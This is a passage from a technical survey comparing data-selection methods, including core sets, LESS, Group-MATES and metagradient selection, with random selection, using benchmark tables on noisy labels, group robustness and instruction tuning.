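Choosing examples jointly helped by less than two points on clean data and by 4 to 10 points on flawed data. When Zhou and colleagues ran greedy selection on digits with 90% of the labels wrong, its early picks were especially bad, and the method had no way to remove them later. Bad early picks also affect every later score, because the algorithm computes those scores with a model trained on the earlier picks.

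A better search does not help if the target set is flawed. When labels are wrong, a model's low loss on the full data partly reflects agreement with the errors. When Zhou and colleagues tested training on a core set alone with flawed data, they therefore measured the outer loss on 100 held-out images, ten from each class.

### Core sets against random selection

Random selection takes almost no computation and is hard to beat. Moser and colleagues collect benchmark results for ResNet-18 trained on different fractions of CIFAR-10. With only 1% of the images, random selection averaged 36.7% accuracy, and only three of eleven other methods averaged higher. The best was GraphCut, which selects examples that are not redundant and averaged 42.8%.

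One of the eleven, Glister, closely resembles Borsos and colleagues' method. It uses validation data for the outer loss, and its scores differ only in replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, as noted in the 2021 paper. Jagielski and colleagues' gradient attack makes the same simplification. The table compares Glister with random selection, on clean data and with 10% of the labels wrong.

| Share of data kept | Random | Glister | Random, wrong labels | Glister, wrong labels |
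|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.7 | 32.9 | 34.6 | 24.5 |
| 5% | 64.5 | 50.7 | 57.2 | 29.0 |
| 10% | 75.7 | 66.3 | 67.8 | 31.7 |
| 20% | 87.1 | 84.8 | 79.6 | 40.2 |
| 30% | 90.2 | 90.9 | 84.5 | 57.2 |
| 50% | 93.3 | 94.0 | 88.2 | 80.6 |
| 90% | 95.2 | 95.6 | 90.6 | 90.2 |
| 100% | 95.6 | 95.6 | 90.8 | 90.8 |

On clean data, Glister overtakes random selection between 20% and 30%, and never leads by more than 0.9 points in the table. With wrong labels, it always trails random selection, in one case by 39 points. These results do not support Moser and colleagues' description of Glister as robust to noise. They also warn that mislabelled examples can dominate the scores of selection methods in general, which may have happened here.

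None of this shows how well the original method would do on the same benchmark. Borsos and colleagues keep the Hessian, and their clearest gains over random selection came when they filled small memories with images of digits.

The ranking of the methods changes with the size of the subset, and Moser and colleagues put the main change at around 10% of the data. Methods that choose easy, typical examples do better below that size, and methods that choose hard examples do better above it. They cite Sorscher and colleagues, who argue that easy examples teach the broad differences between classes, while hard ones help refine the boundary when there is already plenty of data.

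### What an average over the target set hides

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the outer loss in all these methods are both averages. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, studied how core-set selection affects the separate groups that such averages combine. They used ten datasets in which an irrelevant feature correlates with the label. In Waterbirds, for example, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. A model that classified birds only by their background would be right 95% of the time but wrong about every landbird on water and every waterbird on land.

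Models trained on random subsets of Waterbirds kept high average accuracy even when the subsets were very small, but their accuracy on the worst group fell substantially. Different selection methods could also produce core sets with similar average accuracy but very different accuracy on the worst group.

Most of these methods score each example once, then keep the hardest, the easiest or something in between. The table shows worst-group accuracy, in percent, for core sets with 40% of the data. The score is EL2N, which measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the correct label. The last column uses group labels, which developers often don't have.

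| Dataset | Random | Hardest | Easiest | Random, balanced by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2 | 74.6 | 30.2 | 83.3 |
| Cars with misleading backgrounds | 44.8 | 52.0 | 15.6 | 64.0 |
| Online comments | 77.4 | 63.0 | 43.2 | 72.0 |
| Hair in celebrity photographs | 58.9 | 38.3 | 79.0 | 71.1 |

On the bird and car datasets, keeping the hardest examples helped the worst group, and keeping the easiest hurt it badly. This would make sense if the hard examples are often those with a misleading background. But on the comments, both choices did worse than random selection, and on the celebrity photographs, keeping the easiest examples gave the best result of the four.

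With very small core sets, a developer who looks only at average accuracy may choose examples that give poor accuracy on the worst group. On four of the five datasets that Dharmasiri and colleagues examined in most detail, the easiest examples gave higher average accuracy than the hardest. But they gave much lower accuracy on the worst group than random selection did, because the easy examples mostly follow the misleading feature.

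Balancing the groups was not enough to fix this. Dharmasiri and colleagues built small core sets with the same number of examples from each group, but varied how they chose them. Choosing the hardest examples in each group gave lower worst-group accuracy than choosing at random. The highest difficulty scores often go to mislabelled or very unusual examples, and a small core set has few other examples to outweigh them. Leaving out the examples with the top 3% of scores helped in several cases.

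The study did not include methods that re-score after each choice, such as the one that did well on unbalanced streams. Those methods may be less prone to neglecting small groups, because the errors that remain after the easy cases are handled are often concentrated in those groups. They can also address the problem more directly if the outer loss is changed so that every group counts equally. This again requires group labels, but only for the target set.

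## Choosing language-model and multimodal training data for target tasks

A developer who wants a language model to do well on a particular task can choose training data by its joint influence on a few examples of that task. A core set represents the data it is drawn from, but in task-specific selection the target examples may have little in common with most of the available data, and training on a well-chosen subset can give better results than training on all of it.

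### The common recipe

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, applied this idea to instruction tuning, the stage in which a language model learns to follow instructions from example requests and responses. They had a pool of about 270,000 examples and wanted the best 5% for a given task. The recipe has four steps:

1. Take a few examples of the target task.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each one, and average the gradients.
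3. Score every training example by how well its own gradient matches the average.
4. Train on the examples with the highest scores.

The score uses the same one-step estimate as Jagielski and colleagues' gradient attack, but for the opposite purpose. A training step of size η on an example z changes the average loss on the target set T by about

−η ∇L(T)ᵀ ∇L(z)

A close match between the two gradients therefore means a lower target loss. Like the gradient attack, LESS leaves out the Hessian. It sums the estimates over four checkpoints, which come from training the model on a random 5% of the pool with LoRA, a method that freezes the network and trains a small set of added parameters. It then computes every pool example's gradient at each checkpoint and compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers. These stored gradients can be reused for any later task, so scoring the pool for a new target set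 takes less than a minute.

Xia and colleagues made two changes to the basic estimate. Language models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each gradient using earlier ones, so LESS uses Adam's update in place of the training gradient. It also compares only the directions of the vectors, because an example's gradient is an average over the tokens in its response and tends to be larger when the response is short. When gradient size was included, the method heavily favoured short examples and the resulting models were markedly worse.

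*In2Core* (2024) uses the same method but keeps an approximation to the inverse Hessian. It scores 50,000 dialogues against the average gradient of 250 other dialogues, then selects the most helpful half. The scores come from a model already fine-tuned on all 50,000, so a developer who trains only one model saves no compute unless the scoring model is smaller or already exists.

### Where the recipe assumes additivity

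Step 2 can average the target gradients because a first-order score is exactly additive over test examples. In2Core's joint score for a training example is therefore the average of the scores it would get on each of the 250 dialogues.

LESS averages only within each subtask, such as one of the 57 subjects in a general knowledge test. It then gives each training example its highest score on any subtask, so the final score is not additive over test examples. Suppose one example scores 0.9 on one subtask and −0.5 on another, while a second scores 0.3 on both. Averaging across the subtasks would favour the second example, but LESS favours the first, even though that example is estimated to hurt performance on the other subtask.

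Step 3 scores each training example without regard to what else the developer selects. Keeping the top scorers in step 4 then assumes that the effects of training examples are additive, which Xia and colleagues list as a limitation. For example, if a high-scoring example has a duplicate, the method treats the pair as twice as useful as one copy. Xia and colleagues thought the available methods for modelling such interactions required too much computation for language models.

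### What the recipe gains

Xia and colleagues tested LESS on three benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, TydiQA has questions about short passages in nine languages, and BBH has 23 difficult reasoning tasks. Their target sets contained 285, 9 and 69 examples, respectively. The table gives the scores of the trained models.

| Model | Benchmark | All data | Random 5% | LESS 5% |
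|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | MMLU | 51.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | TydiQA | 54.0 | 52.7 | 56.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | BBH | 43.2 | 38.9 | 41.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | MMLU | 54.5 | 53.4 | 54.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | TydiQA | 54.3 | 53.0 | 54.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | BBH | 50.8 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 60.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 |
| Mistral-7B | TydiQA | 57.7 | 56.9 | 60.3 |
| Mistral-7B | BBH | 53.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 |

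LESS beat random selection in all nine cases, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and beat training on the full data in five. Discarding 95% of the pool is a much larger change than the deletions and upweightings that had weak effects in Luo and colleagues' experiments.

Simpler ways of measuring similarity did worse than LESS. On Llama-2-7B, LESS beat BM25, which ranks examples by the words they share with the target, by 1.7 to 3.5 points. RDS, which compares the model's internal representations of the texts, did worse than random selection on all three benchmarks. For a target question in Bengali, both BM25 and RDS picked Bengali text from unrelated tasks, such as detecting hate speech, while LESS picked an English example of answering a question from a passage, the task TydiQA tests.

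The evidence for In2Core is weaker. Its main measure is perplexity on the same 250 dialogues that were used to select the data. Perplexity rises with the average loss per token. Even on that measure, *In2Core* is inconsistent about whether training on the selected half gave better results than training on all the data. On MMLU, which was not used in the selection, a model trained on the selected half scored 30% and one trained on all the data scored 32%. Guessing among four answers would give 25%, so neither model did much better than chance.

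### Learning how training examples interact

*Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining* describes Group-MATES, a 2025 method for selecting data for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. Group-MATES predicts the influence of a whole group of examples instead of adding up their individual influences. It makes these predictions with a second, much smaller model, trained on measurements taken from the language model as it learns.

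The method measures how training on particular data changes the language model's loss on a reference set of 128 examples from a collection of instruction tasks. The small model is a text encoder, which turns each document into a vector. It learns to predict each document's individual influence and to place the vectors so that the similarity between two of them describes how the documents interact. To predict a group's influence, the method weights each member's individual influence by that member's relationships with the others. After a first round of learning, the method also measures documents with unusually large or small predicted influence, which makes the predictions considerably more accurate.

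Suppose three documents have individual influences of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6, and the first two are near-duplicates. Adding up the influences ranks the first two as the best pair, with a total of 1.9. But if their overlap cuts the second document's contribution by 80%, their combined influence is only 1.18, compared with 1.6 for the first and third.

The terms cancellation and amplification come from Hu and colleagues, but the method applies them to adding data instead of removing it. Similar documents therefore tend to cancel, because the second adds little to the first. In an example of amplification, one document used the greatest common divisor to solve an equation and the other defined it. The small model predicted cancellation well but often missed the strongest cases of amplification.

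Checking every pair of documents in a large pool would be impractical, because a million documents make about 500 billion pairs. Group-MATES sorts the pool into 10,000 clusters, so that most of the strong relationships fall within a cluster, and selects from each cluster separately. With a million documents in equal clusters, that leaves about 50 million pairs to check.

The tests used DCLM, a benchmark that fixes how the models train so that only the data varies. With models of 400 million to 3 billion parameters, Group-MATES raised the average score on 22 tasks by a relative 3.5% to 9.4% over random selection. The smallest model scored about 21 out of 100 with random data, so a 9% gain is about two points. According to *Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining*, these gains are nearly twice those of the best methods that score examples individually.

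Modelling interactions between documents accounts for only part of the gain from Group-MATES. With the relationships between documents removed and everything else kept the same, the smallest model still had about two thirds of its advantage over random selection. Better group selection could probably improve results further. In a short experiment at the end of training, choosing data by measured group influence improved results nearly twice as much as using the learned predictions, although measuring group influence takes too much computation for ordinary use.

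### Changing the counts and retraining

Engstrom and colleagues approach the problem without a model of interactions. They record how many times each example in the pool appears in the training data, with a count of zero for unused examples, and adjust these counts repeatedly:

1. Start with a random selection.
2. Train a model on the current selection.
3. Imagine giving every example in the pool, used or not, a little extra weight at one late training step. Compute the metagradient of the target loss with respect to these weights, by differentiating back through training as in the poisoning attack.
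4. Pick a random fraction of the examples. Raise an example's count by one if extra weight would lower the target loss, and lower it by one if extra weight would raise the loss, but never go below zero.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

Within each round, the method still treats influences as additive, because it changes each count as if the others were fixed. It then retrains the model, so the next metagradient reflects the combined effect of the changes. This resembles re-scoring a core set after every addition, except that the method changes the counts of many examples at once and can undo earlier choices.

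The mean-estimation example shows why it matters that later rounds can undo earlier changes. Take the ten numbers as the target set, and let the pool contain one 0 and one 10, each with a count of 1. Training gives θ = 5 and a total target loss of 125. Adding another 0 would lower the loss by 36.1, and dropping the 10 would lower it by 25. Doing both leaves only 0s, which lowers the loss by 25 instead of the 61.1 predicted by adding the two effects. In the next round, the metagradient shows that a 10 would help again, and restoring it brings the loss down to 88.9.

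Updating a random fraction of the counts also helps with duplicates. Two copies of an example have the same metagradient, so updating every count would change both in the same way. If the method updates each count with 20% probability, it changes exactly one copy in 32% of rounds and both in 4%. It then scores both again after retraining.

### Results on image-text data

The multimodal test was DataComp-small, a competition to choose training data from 12.8 million image-caption pairs from the internet. The organisers fix the length of training and the model, which learns to match images with text. They then average the model's results over 38 tasks, such as recognising flowers or reading traffic signs.

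Engstrom and colleagues report that metagradient selection improved on unfiltered data by about twice as much as the previous best entry had. The method overtook earlier entries after only a few rounds. About a fifth of the original pool was no longer online, so they had fewer candidates to choose from.

Metagradient selection used far more information about the target tasks than LESS, which uses a few examples. For 27 of the 38 tasks, its target sets came from data outside the official test, and many of these sets contained tens of thousands of examples. A separate validation set showed whether the gains carried over to examples not used for selection. The competition limits the final training run, but metagradient selection also trains a model in every round.

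### Results on instruction data

For instruction tuning, Engstrom and colleagues used the same pool as Xia and colleagues but a different model, Gemma-2B. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | All data | LESS | Metagradient selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 35.2 | 35.2 | 36.7 |
| MMLU | 41.2 | 41.8 | 42.5 |

The improvement on BBH is larger than on MMLU but less certain. BBH has 920 questions, so 1.5 points is about 14 more correct answers. A score near 36% on that many questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points, although testing the models on the same questions makes the comparison somewhat more precise. MMLU has 18,721 questions, so its smaller difference is less likely to come from the choice of questions.

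The LESS baseline used data selected with another model, while the metagradients came from Gemma-2B itself. This may have put LESS at a disadvantage, but Xia and colleagues found that selecting data with one model and training another did not give consistently worse results than using the same model for both.

### Fitting 270,679 counts to a handful of examples

The method set 270,679 counts using 23 target examples for BBH and 57 for MMLU, or about 11,800 counts per target example for BBH and 4,700 for MMLU. Validation loss generally improved over the rounds, but Engstrom and colleagues also saw signs of overfitting: the selection had started to fit the particular target examples instead of the task.

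A calculation shows how easily this can happen. Suppose no training example has a real effect on a task, but each one's effects on individual target examples vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Averaged over 23 target examples, a training example's effect has a standard deviation of 0.21. The top 5% of training examples would then appear to lower the loss by 0.43 on average, although none of them helps. With 2,300 target examples, the apparent benefit would be only 0.04.

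LESS has the same problem, but it ranks the pool only once. Metagradient selection repeatedly adjusts its selection to better fit the same target set, so there are more chances to overfit to quirks of those examples.

In each round, Engstrom and colleagues measured the loss on a random half of the target set for BBH and a random quarter for MMLU. They kept another 46 BBH examples and 228 MMLU examples for validation. From each run, they took the three rounds with the lowest validation loss, then picked the one with the highest accuracy on all the available examples, including those that had guided the selection. They left out TydiQA because it had too few examples to select with.

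Training directly on the target examples is not a solution. Xia and colleagues tried it and found that it drastically lowered performance.

### Random selection and simple similarity

Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, compared influence scores with simpler similarity measures while keeping the rest of the procedure the same. They went through the target examples in turn, selecting the most similar remaining training example for each, until they had the number they needed. They then trained Llama-2-7B on 500 to 10,000 examples chosen this way or at random.

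One of the simpler measures, RDS+, compared averages of the model's internal representations over a whole text, whereas the RDS baseline that had done so badly against LESS used only the last token's representation. The other simpler measure compared embeddings from a small, ready-made sentence encoder.

LESS clearly did best on BBH, TydiQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. RDS+ did best on school mathematics problems at every size. Random selection was competitive on programming when many examples were selected. It also often matched or beat the two simpler measures on TydiQA and MMLU-Pro, but it usually did worse than targeted selection when only a few examples could be selected.

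LESS always gave the lowest loss on the target set, but a lower loss did not always mean better answers. In another experiment, Nayak and colleagues sorted the pool into ten parts by similarity to the target and trained on 500 examples from each part. With LESS, the target loss rose steadily from the most similar part to the least similar, while the other two measures showed little or no consistent pattern. Yet on four of the five tasks, models trained on the most similar part according to sentence embeddings scored higher on the test than the equivalent LESS models, despite a much higher target loss. Xia and colleagues had also warned that a lower loss does not reliably improve the long answers that many instruction tasks require.

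The advantage of LESS also depended on the pool. When Nayak and colleagues replaced the original pool, Tulu V2, with Dolci Instruct, both simple measures matched or beat LESS on test scores. The link between LESS scores and test results was also less consistent for newer models. In some cases, even training on the best selection did not improve the model's performance.

Gains over random selection tended to shrink as the selection grew. Nayak and colleagues prove an upper bound on the advantage of choosing the examples closest to the target. Part of the bound shrinks in proportion to B^(−1/d), where B is the number of selected examples and d is the number of dimensions in which the method compares them. LESS uses 8,192 dimensions, so increasing B from 500 to 10,000 lowers that part by only 0.04%, too little to explain the shrinking gains on its own. If the gradients vary in only about ten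 dimensions, the reduction is 26%, which fits the results better. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not have.

### Sharing the selection between targets

When a target set covers several tasks, ranking training examples by score can fill most of the selection with examples for one task. Suppose hundreds of programming examples score above 0.4 on programming tasks, but even the best history examples score only 0.1 on history. If each example is ranked by its highest score on any task, the selection may contain no history examples. This could happen just because programming examples resemble one another more, even if the model has no more to learn from them.

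Nayak and colleagues tested a version of this rule that scores each training example by its highest match with any single target example. It did consistently worse than other rules on three of the five benchmarks, and they suggest that it chose data close to only some of the targets. Choosing training examples for each target example in turn worked best for small selections. For larger ones, methods that spread the selection across the whole target set and limit the effect of near-duplicates or outliers worked better. These patterns did not hold consistently on Dolci Instruct.

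Another remedy is to adjust the scores. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) introduces BIDS, which rescales influence scores to make them comparable between tasks. It then selects training examples step by step, each time favouring the tasks that the examples already selected serve least. A training example's value therefore depends on the earlier selections, so BIDS is also not additive over training examples.

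### What selection costs

Nayak and colleagues gave every method the same number of training examples but not the same amount of compute. Random selection takes almost no compute, whereas LESS needs a gradient for every example in the pool.

In Xia and colleagues' experiments, computing these gradients took 48 hours on one graphics processor. LESS computes a gradient for each of the 270,000 examples at each of four checkpoints, about as many as in four training passes through the entire pool. A developer with only one target task could use that compute to train on the entire pool instead, which gave better results than LESS for Llama-2-7B on MMLU and BBH. LESS needs less compute per task when the developer reuses the stored gradients for many tasks.

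A smaller model can also do the scoring. Xia and colleagues found that a 14-million-parameter model could select useful data for much larger models of the same family, although it could not do the tasks itself. Nayak and colleagues had similar success with a 135-million-parameter model.

For Group-MATES, selection took about 12% of the total compute with the 400-million-parameter model and 7% with the 1-billion-parameter model. In the best case, the language model reached a given score with 43% fewer tokens than with random selection (a 1.75-fold reduction), which saved more compute than selection used. Metagradient selection is harder to justify for a single model, because every round includes a full training run and a metagradient computation that takes more compute than the run itself.
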